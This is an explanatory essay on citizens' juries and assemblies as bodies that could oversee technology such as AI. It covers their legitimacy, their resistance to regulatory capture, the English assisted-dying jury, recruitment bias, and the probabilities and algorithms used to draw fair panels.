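# Citizens' juries and similar bodies as overseers of powerful technology: legitimacy and resistance to capture

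## What citizens' juries are, and what capture and legitimacy mean

A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it over several days and give an answer. Political scientists class it as a kind of mini-public, meaning any group of ordinary people, picked wholly or partly at random, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report. The best-known relative is the citizens' assembly, which is larger and sits for weeks or months. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes such bodies, counts 733 of them between 1986 and October 2023, on subjects from town planning to abortion law.

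Some advocates now want mini-publics to oversee fast-moving technology, above all artificial intelligence. They expect companies, governments and lobbies to find people drawn by lot harder to steer than officials or appointed experts. Capture occurs when a powerful group steers a public decision towards its own interest and away from the public's. A decision is legitimate if people ought to accept it. A few juries and assemblies have already taken up AI. One of them, made up of 29 residents of Snohomish County in the US state of Washington, wrote 35 recommendations in spring 2026, according to KNKX's local radio report *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

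### One jury from letter to report

In 2023 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British policy and research centre, commissioned England's first citizens' jury on assisted dying, meaning the supply of lethal drugs by health professionals to patients who ask to end their lives. The Council was the convener, the body that orders a mini-public and receives its report. A charity, the AB Charitable Trust, funded the jury and had no say in its design. The organiser, which ran the sessions, was the research agency Hopkins Van Mil. *Exploring public views on assisted dying in England* (Hopkins, Ingram and colleagues, 2025), by the agency's director and her co-authors, describes the whole process.

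To recruit the jury, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit named after the old word for choosing people by lottery, sent letters to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, inviting any adult living there to volunteer. Only 147 people did, about two for every hundred letters. The volunteers gave their age, gender, ethnicity, education, region and a few other details, including their current opinion on assisted dying. An algorithm then drew 34 of them at random, with the condition that the group roughly match the population of England on those traits, a method called stratified selection. The 34 included four extra people to cover dropouts, and four did drop out before the start.

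The remaining 30 each received £440. The organiser lent laptops and internet connections to those who needed them and offered help with childcare. The jury's remit was three questions: whether the law should change to permit assisted dying, what a new law should include and exclude, and what else should change if the law stayed as it was. The jurors met for 24 hours in total between April and June 2024, mostly online on weekday evenings, and finished with a Friday evening and a Saturday together in London.

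The jurors heard 20 presentations and watched five films about people with direct experience. The organiser told them beforehand whether each speaker was an informant, who would describe the range of views, or an advocate. Advocates always appeared in pairs, one for changing the law and one against. Two academic lawyers, known as Jury Friends, answered factual questions throughout, and facilitators kept the small groups talking.

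Two jurors were ill on the last day. Of the 28 who voted, 20 wanted the law changed, seven did not and one was undecided. The majority wanted to limit assisted dying to people with terminal conditions, but the jury could not agree on how close to death a patient must be. Everyone wanted more money for palliative care. The Council published the votes in September 2024 and the full analysis the following March.

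The jury had no binding power. A backbench MP introduced an assisted dying bill late in 2024, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2025) briefed the House of Lords on where it matched the jury's findings and where it differed. The elected House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025. Opponents in the Lords then filed more than 1,200 amendments, and the bill ran out of time, according to Associated Press' *Time runs out for assisted dying bill for England and Wales* (2026). On 11 September 2026 the Commons rejected an almost identical bill by 286 votes to 270, according to Pylas (2026), in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, so the jury's main recommendation is not law. In Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, the legislature approved plans for legalisation in May 2024, after a citizens' jury of its own.

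### The main formats

The English citizens' jury descends from two inventions of around 1970. In Germany, the sociologist Peter Dienel devised the planning cell in 1969 or 1970, according to the eulogy *Peter C. Dienel*. In the United States, the political scientist Ned Crosby conceived the citizens' jury in 1971, while writing a dissertation on social ethics, and ran the first one in 1974. He wanted a process that would strengthen reason and empathy among citizens discussing policy or judging candidates, according to *Our history* by the Jefferson Center, which he founded to develop the method.

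The two differ mainly in who guides the discussion. Crosby's jury has facilitators. Dienel's cells, usually several working on the same problem at once, hear experts and then split into small groups without facilitators. Dienel's son, who continues the work, explains in newDemocracy's *Planning Cells with Hans-Liudger Dienel* that his father meant the design to be immune to "bad" facilitators. This was an early protection against capture, but Česnulaitytė points out in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of an OECD study, that without a facilitator nothing stops confident members from dominating. The younger Dienel, however, thinks the small groups draw out less confident members.

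The consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology created in 1987, dealt with technology from the start. About 16 citizens spend a preparatory weekend learning the subject and deciding what to ask. They then question a panel of scientists, practitioners and policymakers in public, and withdraw to write recommendations, on which they normally have to agree unanimously. Finally, they present the text to the experts and politicians. James Fishkin's deliberative poll, developed in 1988, does not require agreement. A few hundred people fill in a questionnaire, discuss the issue with each other and with experts for a day or two, and fill in the questionnaire again so the organizers can measure how their answers changed.

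The citizens' assembly came last, in British Columbia, Canada, in 2004. The province wanted a new electoral system and asked citizens to design it because party loyalty might have swayed the politicians. The worry was capture by the legislators themselves.

| Format | Origin | Average size | Average length | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | Crosby, United States, 1971 | 34 | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
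| Planning cell | Dienel, Germany, about 1970 | 24 | 3.2 days in a row | A joint citizens' report |
| Consensus conference | Danish Board of Technology, 1987 | 16 | 4 days over 2 weeks | Recommendations by consensus |
| Deliberative poll | Fishkin, United States, 1988 | 226 | 1.6 days in a row | Opinions before and after |
| Citizens' assembly | British Columbia, Canada, 2004 | 90 | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations |

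Česnulaitytė calculated the averages from 289 cases between 1986 and 2019. She counted only bodies that a public authority had commissioned, so a jury like Nuffield's would not qualify. The number of cases also varies widely between rows, with 115 juries but only six assemblies.

A body's name is a poor guide to its format. Britain held many citizens' juries around 2000, but their quality was doubtful and they had little effect, and the label fell into disrepute. That is probably why British organisers later used "assembly" for bodies that had the size and length of juries. In Canada, a jury is often called a "reference panel". Size and duration are a safer guide. A jury usually has 12 to 50 members and sits for a few days, while an assembly usually has 50 to 200 members and meets over weeks or months.

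Chwalisz notes in an annex to the same OECD study that academics and civil society groups developed most of these formats and public authorities took them up later. The authority that now orders a jury is therefore often one of the parties whose conduct the jury is supposed to examine.

### Capture

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry will usually obtain the regulation it wants and make sure it works in its favour. He reasoned that the few firms already in an industry gain a lot from a licensing rule that keeps out competitors, so they organise and lobby for it, while each customer loses too little to make fighting it worthwhile.

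Stigler's account makes capture close to the normal condition of regulation. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They define capture as the repeated directing of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the intent and action of the industry itself. Under this definition, a rule that pleases an industry is not enough to show capture, since the rule may also be good policy. Anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it, and trace that shift to the industry.

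The political theorist Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, uses "capture" more widely, for the various ways wealthy and powerful actors shape public policy to their advantage, whether in writing a law or in carrying it out. This wider sense suits mini-publics better, because the powerful party that wants a particular answer may be a ministry rather than a company. Bagg also uses "capture" and "corruption" interchangeably, but it helps to reserve "corruption" for crude means such as bribes, threats and promised favours, because much capture happens without them.

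An industry usually captures an ordinary regulator in one of four ways. First, it can influence who gets the job, so that the official sympathises with it from the start. Second, it can influence the official through career prospects, because someone who hopes to work for the regulated firms in five years has a reason not to antagonise them, even if nobody ever mentions a job.

Less visibly, an agency that depends on the industry for its facts often ends up favouring the industry by default, which Bagg, following the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, calls information capture. Opening the process to everyone does not necessarily help. Public participation in American rule-making was meant to counter industry's influence, but Bagg judges that industry has largely co-opted it for decades. The last way is through a shared outlook, which Bagg calls cultural capture, a term he takes from James Kwak.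 Officials who move in the same circles as the people they regulate come to see problems as those people do. This fits awkwardly with Carpenter and Moss's definition, since a shared outlook can form without anyone at the company intending it.

Regulators of advanced technology are vulnerable to capture in four ways. Few people understand a new system well, and many of those have worked for the firms that build it, so governments recruit officials from a small pool. The firms can outbid any public salary. They also hold much of the information a regulator needs, such as test results on an unreleased product. Engineers at the regulator and the firms have often trained in the same departments. In frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, the handful of companies being regulated are also the main employers and the main source of facts.

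For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, nine named information management, and seven named cultural capture through the industry's prestige. These are informed opinions, but they do not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for any particular rule.

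### Legitimacy

A decision can gain legitimacy from who takes part, how the process runs, or what results. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput. An elected parliament relies heavily on input legitimacy, because every adult can vote for its members and vote them out. A citizens' jury is not elected, so its claim to input legitimacy is that everyone had a similar chance of being invited and that its members resemble the population.

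Opponents of assisted dying attacked the Nuffield jury on this ground. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, said the jurors appeared "highly partisan". SPUC's article *Citizens’ jury that backed assisted suicide law not “impartial”, campaigners warn* stressed that 17 of the 28 voters had supported a change in the law before hearing any evidence. The figure is right, but 17 of 28 is 61 per cent, and a survey of about 2,000 people that February had put support among the English public at 69 per cent. If a jury should mirror the public, this one began slightly too sceptical. The complaint has force only if a jury should start evenly divided, or with no opinions at all, as one might want in a criminal trial. People who call for "balanced" juries do not always say which of these they mean.

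The votes also changed less than the headline suggests. Between the first session and the last, support among the 28 jurors rose from 17 to 20 and opposition from five to seven, while the undecided fell from six to one. Some jurors said they had changed their minds several times.

The quality of the process is a separate matter, and here the organiser could point to the paired advocates and to a four-person content group with differing views on assisted dying, which checked the materials for balance. An outside evaluator, Leah Holmes Consulting, sat in on every session, and its *Evaluation of a Citizens’ Jury and survey process* (2025) is warmly favourable. The Council appointed the evaluator itself, which is common practice but a reason to read the praise with some care. A jury can also fail in its results, either by recommending something unworkable or by giving sensible advice that changes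 nothing.

Perceived legitimacy is a separate matter of whether people do accept a decision. One member of the Council's staff told the evaluator that if 2,000 people say one thing and 30 say another, "in the public's mind something doesn't compute". The evaluator found early signs that audiences thought the jury credible, but apparently only when someone explained the method along with the findings. A jury can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. The public may see a fair jury as 30 strangers with no mandate, or may trust a captured one because choosing members by lottery looks fair.

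### Five places to look for capture

Bagg argues that lotteries can block capture that elections and appointments allow, because jurors have no regulatory career to protect and soon return to their ordinary work. But a jury's independence depends on people who are not chosen by lot. Atwood and Bozentko (2025), of the centre that Crosby founded, list random recruitment, expert witnesses, neutral facilitation and an informed final product among a jury's main elements. Assessing the risk of capture also requires looking at who commissions the jury and who handles its report.

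Each of these five parts has a weak point. The result of the lottery depends on who answers the letter and which traits the recruiter chooses to balance. The convener decides whether there will be a jury and what it may be asked, and a panel told to consider how to introduce a technology cannot easily recommend against introducing it. Someone has to select the witnesses who give evidence, and on a technical subject the best-informed witnesses may work for the companies concerned. During the discussion, a facilitator decides who speaks next and often which wording goes up on the screen. In the follow-up, after the jurors have gone home, the convener can cherry-pick, adopting the recommendations that suit it and dropping the rest.

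## Why choosing people by lottery is expected to resist capture

Bagg argues that choosing people by lottery closes three of the four usual routes to capture: influence over who gets the job, the prospect of a later career, and a shared outlook. A lottery does not address the fourth, which is who supplies the facts, and much of the dispute over juries and assemblies concerns this weakness.

### Three routes that a lottery closes

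Suppose a panel has to review a merger between two telecommunications firms. If a minister appoints the members, the firms can lobby the minister for sympathetic ones. If voters elect them, the firms can pay for campaigns. If they are drawn by lottery, there is nobody to lobby over the choice. The firms could try to rig the draw, but Bagg considers this especially difficult because lotteries are simple and transparent, which also helps explain why factions that distrusted each other agreed to use them. This argument is stronger for names pulled from a drum than for the algorithms that balance modern panels, because few onlookers can check an algorithm.

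The firms have less to offer a seated juror than an official. An official may hope for a job in the industry, and also needs the good opinion of senior colleagues, a party or a profession. A bus driver who serves on a jury for a week has neither motive. The firms could still bribe or threaten the driver, but Bagg argues that the authorities can police such crude methods far more easily than an official's unspoken hopes of a job. Courts already protect trial jurors from interference with anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial. Bagg acknowledges that concern for reputation also keeps many officials to professional standards, and that jurors lack this pressure.

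The remaining advantage is a difference in outlook between jurors and officials. Even a diverse group of officials tends to acquire the same habits, such as deference to expert opinion and attention to party advantage. Bagg grants that many of these habits serve the public well, but they also give officials shared blind spots, which matter most when experts are wrong or overconfident. Ordinary people know less about politics, but their political opinions are less central to their identity, so they may be more willing to change their minds when they hear new evidence. This advantage is less certain than the others because a lottery cannot correct a prejudice that most of the public shares.

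### Shutting out every reason

The political theorist Peter Stone offers a more general argument, which Bagg adopts. A minister choosing a panel may have good reasons for picking someone, such as experience or honesty, and bad ones, such as friendship or a donation. Any procedure that lets good reasons influence the choice lets bad ones in too. A lottery excludes both kinds. Stone concludes that a lottery makes sense whenever the benefit of excluding bad reasons outweighs the harm of excluding good ones.

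By this test, a lottery would be a bad way to choose a surgeon, because surgery depends heavily on skill. Bagg thinks a lottery is better suited to choosing a panel that decides whether an official ruling favoured a private interest, because ordinary people could learn that task in days and the temptation to stack the panel is strong.

Stone's argument applies to the choice of jurors but not to their verdict, because both good and bad reasons can influence jurors once witnesses begin to speak. Stratified selection also deliberately lets some reasons back into the choice of jurors, because somebody has to decide which characteristics of the population the panel should match. They might choose region and education, for instance, but not ownership of shares in the firms concerned.

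### Athens, Italy and the French budget committee

The Athenian courts are the best-known precedent. *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (Owen and Smith, 2018) describes how they worked in their developed form. Each year the city drew 6,000 citizens by lot to serve in the courts. For each sitting, officials drew jurors from those willing to serve, divided them into groups by lot, and assigned each group to a courtroom by another lot. Checks at the entrance kept out anyone assigned to another courtroom. A court had between 501 and 1,501 jurors, depending on the seriousness of the case, and sat for a single day. The jurors heard both sides and decided without discussing the case among themselves.

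In the fifth century BC, an Athenian juror belonged to the same court for the whole year, so a defendant could find out well in advance who would judge him. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from Aristotle's school, names the general Anytus as the first man to bribe a court. He was tried for losing the fortress of Pylos, around 409 BC, and acquitted. By the early fourth century, the Athenians were assigning jurors to courts on the day of the trial. The treatise does not present this reform as a response to Anytus, but it would have made bribery like his harder, because a briber who learned the jurors' names on the morning of a one-day trial had to reach at least 251 people in a few hours.

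The lot was therefore only part of the protection, since the size of the courts, the late draw and the short sitting also made bribery harder. The blog post *The Principle of Rotation* (2019) discusses a 1972 book in which the classicist E. S. Staveley went further, calling rotation in Athens "more fundamental by far" than the lot. Owen and Smith make a similar point about the Council, the body of 500 that prepared business for the citizens' assembly. A lottery filled it afresh every year, nobody could serve more than twice, and its chairman, also drawn by lot, held the post for a day.

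Oliver Dowlen, whose history of political lotteries Bagg relies on, argues that the Athenians introduced them to stop ambitious men from placing their followers in office. The Italian republics of the late Middle Ages used them to prevent any one faction from manipulating elections. Venice alternated lots and votes over several rounds to choose the 41 electors who then picked its doge, or head of state, so nobody could know at the start whom to bribe. These lotteries rarely drew on the whole population. In Florence they mainly rotated power among competing business elites. A lottery can therefore obstruct capture without producing a panel that resembles the public, and Bagg concludes that resemblance and resistance to capture are separate goals.

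The most detailed evidence comes from nineteenth-century parliaments. In *Bridging the Gap*, Cirone and Van Coppenolle studied the budget committee of the French Chamber of Deputies from 1877 to 1914. Every year a lottery divided the chamber into 11 groups. Each group met briefly, appointed three of its members to the committee and then dissolved. Because the groups were random, a faction could not know which groups its members would be in or plan who would vote for whom. Under this system the committee had more young, centrist and middle-class members and fewer from the wealthy elite. Deputies who got onto the committee through a lucky draw were also more likely to become ministers later, so the seats were valuable.

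In 1910 the parties took control of the appointments. They again favoured elites, and also picked loyal party members. The most cohesive parties had been the most likely to vote for the change. Cirone and Van Coppenolle found similar lotteries that ended in similar ways in Denmark, the Netherlands, Austria and Imperial Germany. They argue that weak parties accept a lottery because each fears that another will seize the committee, while a strong party has an interest in abolishing the lottery because it can get the seats it wants through elections or appointments. For the Dutch case, between 1868 and 1888, Zubek and van der Togt instead emphasise the need to make committees better sources of information, in *Committees, Lotteries and Institutional Reform*. In Stone's terms, the harm from excluding good reasons may have grown.

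The French case is good evidence that random grouping makes it harder to stack a committee. It is weaker evidence about citizens' juries, because the lottery only assigned elected politicians to groups, and those politicians still chose the committee.

### What the odds are

How well a lottery keeps a faction from winning a majority depends on the size of the panel and of the faction. Suppose 25 per cent of the population will always vote the way a certain company wants, and an organiser draws a panel of 12 at random. The faction needs seven seats for a majority. There are 792 ways to choose seven seats out of 12, so the chance that the faction gets exactly seven is 792 × 0.25⁷ × 0.75⁵, or about 1.15 per cent. Adding the chances of eight or more seats brings the total to 1.4 per cent.

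This is the binomial formula. If the panel has n members and the faction's share of the pool is p, the chance that it gets exactly k seats is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k seats out of n. To find the chance of a majority, one adds up the results for every k from the smallest majority to n. The formula treats each seat as a separate draw, which is close enough to the truth when the population is large.

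| Panel size | Votes for a majority | Faction is 25% of the pool | Faction is 40% | Faction is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 1.4% | 16% | 53% |
| 25 | 13 | 0.3% | 15% | 69% |
| 100 | 51 | about 1 in 47 million | 2% | 82% |
| 501 | 251 | negligible | about 3 in a million | 99% |

A faction that makes up a quarter of the pool is unlikely to control even a small jury. At 40 per cent, small juries become risky, and going from 12 members to 25 hardly reduces the risk, so a much larger body is needed. Above half, a larger body makes capture more likely, because a large sample closely matches its pool, and most of the pool now belongs to the faction.

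The pool is the people who agree to serve, and the faction's share of it can be much higher than its share of the population. If the company's supporters are twice as likely as other people to accept an invitation, 25 per cent of the population becomes 40 per cent of the pool. If they are between three and four times as likely, it becomes 55 per cent. When only about two in a hundred invitation letters produce a volunteer, as with the Nuffield jury, a campaign urging supporters to reply could make a difference of that size. Stratified selection would correct for this only if the faction's members differed from other people on the traits that the organiser balances.

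A high voting threshold makes it harder for a faction to win a verdict but easier to block one, which would suit a company that is happy with things as they are. Suppose a panel of 25 needs a four-fifths majority, or 20 votes, to reach a verdict. A faction with 25 per cent of the pool then has about one chance in 80 million of winning a verdict on its own votes. But it needs only six seats to block one, and it will get six or more about 62 per cent of the time. For a faction with 40 per cent of the pool, that figure is 97 per cent.

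All these figures describe only the draw. Afterwards, members of a faction may persuade other jurors, and a juror with no prior loyalty may be misled by a witness or bribed. The faction's share of the population can also change before the draw. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, expect that if lotteries decided who held power, energy companies would spend money to shape public opinion about climate change, much as they would under elections. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who wants to replace elected legislatures with bodies drawn by lot, replies that advertising can win support for a likeable candidate but gives people little guidance on the details of a law. Landa and Pevnick think he exaggerates the difference, because well-funded groups could promote a broad ideology and leave the details to those who adopt it.

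The reviewer in Boston Review's *Lottocracy* raises a related objection to Guerrero. If powerful interests can capture what voters think, it is unclear why people drawn from those voters would think differently. Guerrero answers that they would hear from experts, advocates and people with a stake in the issue before deciding. That answer relies heavily on whoever arranges the hearings.

### Objections about the jurors

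The strongest objections concern accountability. Most were made against lottocracy, a system in which people chosen by lot make the laws, but they also apply to any jury whose verdict influences decisions.

Landa and Pevnick argue that the wish for re-election restrains politicians. They agree that elections give voters only crude control, since a single vote has to judge years of decisions on many subjects. But a politician who sells out too openly risks losing office. Someone drawn by lot will leave office whatever happens and has only one chance to profit from it. If a trade group became known for giving good jobs to people who had served on a citizens' body, later members of that body would be tempted to favour the group. On this view, the career incentive that Bagg thinks a lottery removes would return, without voters to restrain it.

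The complaint that jurors are unaccountable is old. In *The Wasps*, a comedy Aristophanes staged in 422 BC, a juror boasts that jurors, unlike any other public authority, "cannot be called to account". A commenter on the blog post *How Athenians Managed the Political Unaccountability of Citizens* (2014) quotes the line to argue that modern jurors should do little more than judge, and should not propose policies.

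Landa and Pevnick consider three possible safeguards and find fault with each:

- **Civic duty.** Some jurors would act honestly, but each would know that one person's selling out makes little difference to the general standard.
- **Punishment.** Many historical systems punished officeholders for misconduct. But the threat of punishment would put off cautious people, so those who agreed to serve would be less like the public, even if they matched it on age and sex.
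- **Resemblance to the public.** A panel that mirrors the population would not normally pass a law that most people hate. It might still vote itself generous pay, or grant a favour to a small interest group in the hope of a reward.

Compulsory service would solve the problem with punishment, but Landa and Pevnick think it would restrict individual freedom too much. Dimitri Courant disagrees in his chapter of Gastil and Wright's *Legislature by Lot* (2019). He points out that several countries already compel people to sit on trial juries, and that a jury of volunteers would make people wonder whose interests the volunteers served. Bagg would also make service on his proposed juries compulsory.

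In *Against Lottocracy* (2018), Umbers argues that rule by lot creates objectionable inequalities between the few who hold power and everyone else. He has also argued that people who serve briefly are much less visible than politicians, and that the public cannot hold people to account if it never notices them. Cristina Lafont's objection is about democratic standing, so it would apply even if every juror were honest. As Elstub and Khoban summarise it in *Citizens' assemblies*, the public has not authorised the members and cannot hold them to account. The members may also change their minds as they deliberate and end up with views that most people do not share. If their decision were binding, everyone else would have to defer blindly. In the discussion *Debating Sortition*, Lafont describes this as empowering "the tiny, tiny few". She does not object to assemblies that challenge the majority's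 opinion or alert it to a problem.

Abizadeh (2020), in *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition*, accepts much of this, including that a lottery neither holds anyone to account nor lets the people act politically through their votes. But he thinks elections are bad at impartiality and equality, so he would keep an elected chamber and fill a second one by lot, as he proposes for the Canadian Senate. Politicians' wish for re-election gives voters a hold over them, but it also gives one to the donors who pay for campaigns. Landa and Pevnick trust well-designed elections to give voters the upper hand, while Abizadeh wants a second body on which donors have no such hold.

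The objection about later jobs is weaker for shorter tasks. To influence 13 of 25 jurors this way, a company would need to be known to new jurors for rewarding former ones, and investigators would presumably hear of it too. Unlike a legislator who sits for several years, a juror who serves for a week has no time to make friends in an industry and become useful to it. The risk that members will vote themselves benefits also depends on the task. The draft paper behind *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* therefore proposes short-lived juries of 500 to 1,000 people that choose between options put forward by elected legislators. The paper warns that a standing body able to set its own agenda could interfere with its members' pay and with the lottery itself.

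No one can settle the argument with data because no state has a government chosen purely by lot, and Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that their comparison is theoretical. The nearest evidence comes from elected politicians with term limits. Susan Miller and two colleagues found in 2011 that in the lower chambers of US states, shorter term limits shifted power from legislators to organised interest groups. This counts against the idea that brief service alone protects against capture. But these legislators belonged to parties, dealt with every subject and could seek another office afterwards, so the finding applies more to a legislature drawn by lot than to a jury considering one question.

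### Objections about the staff around them

Jurors who arrive knowing little depend on the people who brief them, so officials, facilitators and experts could sway a jury even if no juror could be bought. Landa and Pevnick call this danger bureaucratic capture. Members who rotate quickly cannot check what civil servants tell them about existing law and its effects, and civil servants who dislike a decision can delay carrying it out until the members' terms end. Bagg cites Umbers as predicting that the facilitators of a legislature drawn by lot would become powerful figures whom lobbies would go to great lengths to capture.

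Landa and Pevnick present the length of service as a dilemma. Short terms favour the bureaucracy because members do not learn enough to challenge the staff, but long terms favour special interests because lobbies have more time to cultivate members. They see a similar trade-off over power. Giving the body power over important matters makes it worth capturing, but without that power it does little to fix the problems of elected government. If a chamber drawn by lot could only approve or reject laws, for example, the elected legislature could propose laws that the chamber would find only slightly better than the present situation.

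Owen and Smith had already defended quick rotation and narrow mandates as ways to protect the members, and they also wanted rules like those against jury tampering. They were criticising a plan for a chamber whose members would serve longer and set their own agenda, and they found no historical precedent for a powerful body that combined a lottery with such broad tasks. Landa and Pevnick object that Owen and Smith's own design includes a central administration to inform and organise the members, so rotation would protect them from lobbyists but make them more dependent on that administration.

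Bagg accepts this criticism for any body that writes laws. Legislation has no fixed subject, and each decision affects others, so members would need years of training, and whoever trained them could manipulate them. Bagg instead proposes citizen oversight juries with a narrower task. Each would answer a yes-or-no question, under standards fixed in advance, about whether one official decision favoured a private interest. Jurors would still depend on others for their facts, but these would be opposing advocates, whose interests would be obvious and who would have strong reason to expose each other's omissions. The jury would still need some staff, and the legislature that set it up might do so in a biased way, though Bagg notes that this is true of any oversight body. Another approach is to put former jurors in charge of the staff. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a standing council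 of former assembly members oversees the officials who run its citizens' assemblies.

The good record of existing juries and assemblies only partly answers either kind of objection. Owen and Smith suspect that lobbies have left these bodies alone partly because they have had little power. Landa and Pevnick agree, noting that the results of deliberative polls bind nobody, and that it was hard to tell in advance who would win or lose from the decisions of the assembly on British Columbia's voting system. They recommend that the public treat a panel's findings as useful information but not as authoritative, because the more readily people defer to a panel, the more a lobby gains by capturing it. They conclude that better safeguards could eventually make a panel more vulnerable, by giving people fewer reasons to doubt it.

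## How the panel is drawn, and how the draw can be skewed

Like the Nuffield jury's organisers, most organisers send invitations at random and then draw the panel from the people who volunteer. The draw has to meet quotas, which are upper and lower limits on the number of members from each group.

### Who gets a letter and who replies

Inviting people at random is harder without a central population register, which the Nordic countries keep, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025). Organisers in Britain and the United States use postal lists, which under-represent rural areas and households that do not speak English, among others. In Germany every municipality keeps its own register, and organisers have to apply to each one. For a national assembly on nutrition, they wanted to send 20,000 letters through at most 80 municipalities while giving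 every resident the same chance of being invited. Many municipalities were unwilling to let them sample more than about a tenth of the residents. Organisers coped by loosening their limits on letters and municipalities, until Gölz and colleagues found methods that satisfy all the conditions at once.

Most people who are invited do not accept. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, examined 343 juries, assemblies and similar bodies with known acceptance rates, drawn from an OECD database. The median rate was 4 per cent. Nine in ten were below 11 per cent, and four exceeded 40 per cent. About half the entries in the database lack a rate, and organisers calculate it in different ways. For a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, recruiters contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so the acceptance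 rate was 55 or 23 per cent, depending on which group is counted.

Some practitioners expect better pay and permanent assemblies that people have heard of to raise the rates. Spada and Peixoto doubt that permanence will raise them much. The Belgian assembly in the database had a rate of 3 per cent, while one in Georgia, a country with almost no experience of such bodies, reached 44 per cent. Even compulsory service would not remove the skew entirely, since American trial juries still lean towards white, older and better-educated people.

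People who accept an invitation to serve differ from those who refuse. Spada and Peixoto cite a study by Vincent Jacquet that found six reasons for refusing: absorption in private life, doubts about one's own political ability, dislike of public meetings, scheduling conflicts, alienation from politics, and a belief that the assembly would change nothing. Graduates accept more often than other people, and so do people interested in the topic. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, based on a real climate panel, in which 20 per cent of the population but only four of the 100 volunteers are relatively unconcerned about climate change.

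### What quotas can and cannot repair

Quotas correct imbalances that organisers can measure. If graduates are a third of the population but two-thirds of the pool, a quota can hold them to about a third of the seats. Organisers typically set quotas in four to eight categories, such as age, region and education, and allow a little slack. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

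But a quota only fixes how many people from a group sit on the panel, not which members of the group volunteer. Suppose a fifth of young adults follow politics closely, and they are eight times as likely as other young adults to accept an invitation. Young volunteers who follow politics closely will then outnumber the rest two to one. If the panel has six seats for young adults, about four will go to people who follow politics closely, although a cross-section would have about one. The panel will still match the population on age. Similarly, a quota can balance supporters and opponents of a policy, but if people with strong views are the most likely to reply, both sides will consist mostly of committed people.

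An organiser could ask volunteers how interested they are in politics and set a quota on the answers. This would help, though the uninterested people who volunteer may still differ from those who threw the letter away. Organisers would also have to decide which other traits to balance, and Spada and Peixoto ask whether these should include personality types or styles of decision-making. Survey researchers can instead give more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond, but a jury cannot easily do this because each member's vote counts equally.

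The Irish Citizens' Assembly, which considered abortion and several other subjects between 2016 and 2018, excluded people who had campaigned on abortion. According to The Irish Times' *Who exactly are the citizens in the Citizens’ Assembly*, members also had to confirm they would not act as advocates for any lobby group campaigning on the assembly's subjects. Such rules keep out activists but do little to exclude people who sympathise with a campaign without taking part in it.

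Small panels also limit what quotas can do. The median panel in the OECD database has 40 members. If 60 per cent of the public favours a policy, 95 out of 100 random panels of that size will start with between 45 and 75 per cent in favour. A small panel also cannot reflect every combination of traits. Spada and Peixoto imagine a population with five equal groups for each of age, income, education and region, and two for gender. That makes 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel would need at least 1,250 members to include one person of each kind.

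### Choosing the fairest lottery

Once the quotas are set, somebody has to find a panel that meets them. Suppose the pool has n volunteers and the panel has k seats, and call a panel valid if it fills every seat and meets every quota. Any method of drawing gives each valid panel P some probability λ(P), and these probabilities add up to 1. Volunteer i's chance of serving is

πᵢ = the sum of λ(P) over all valid panels P that include i

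Every panel has k members, so the n volunteers' chances of selection add up to k and average k/n. Ideally everyone would have that chance, but quotas normally make this impossible. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) describes a climate assembly with 1,000 volunteers and 100 seats, at least 16 of them for people who are not very concerned about climate change. If only 50 volunteers fit that description, their chances average at least 32 per cent, while those of the other 950 average under 9 per cent. The problem is to choose the probability λ(P) of drawing each possible panel P so that the volunteers' chances are as equal as the quotas allow.

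"As equal as possible" can mean several things. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) uses a rule called leximin, which makes the lowest chance of being selected in the pool as high as possible, then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on.

Suppose twelve people volunteer for a climate panel of four. The quotas require exactly two members to be worried about climate change and exactly two to have a degree.

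| | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | A, B, C, D, E, F | G, H |
| Unworried | M | J, K, L |

A valid panel is either "paired", with two worried graduates and two unworried non-graduates, or "mixed", with one person from each of the four cells. If the organiser used only paired panels, G, H and M could never serve. With only mixed panels, M would always serve and A would have a one-in-six chance of serving.

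Eight worried volunteers share two seats, so their average chance is 25 per cent and the lowest chance in the pool cannot be higher than that. Tossing a coin to choose between a paired and a mixed panel, then filling it at random, reaches this limit:

- A to F each have ½ × 2/6 + ½ × 1/6 = 25 per cent.
- G and H each have ½ × 0 + ½ × 1/2 = 25 per cent.
- J, K and L each have ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 50 per cent.
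- M has ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 50 per cent.

Using paired panels more often would push G and H below 25 per cent, and using mixed panels more often would push A to F below 25 per cent, so this is the leximin solution.

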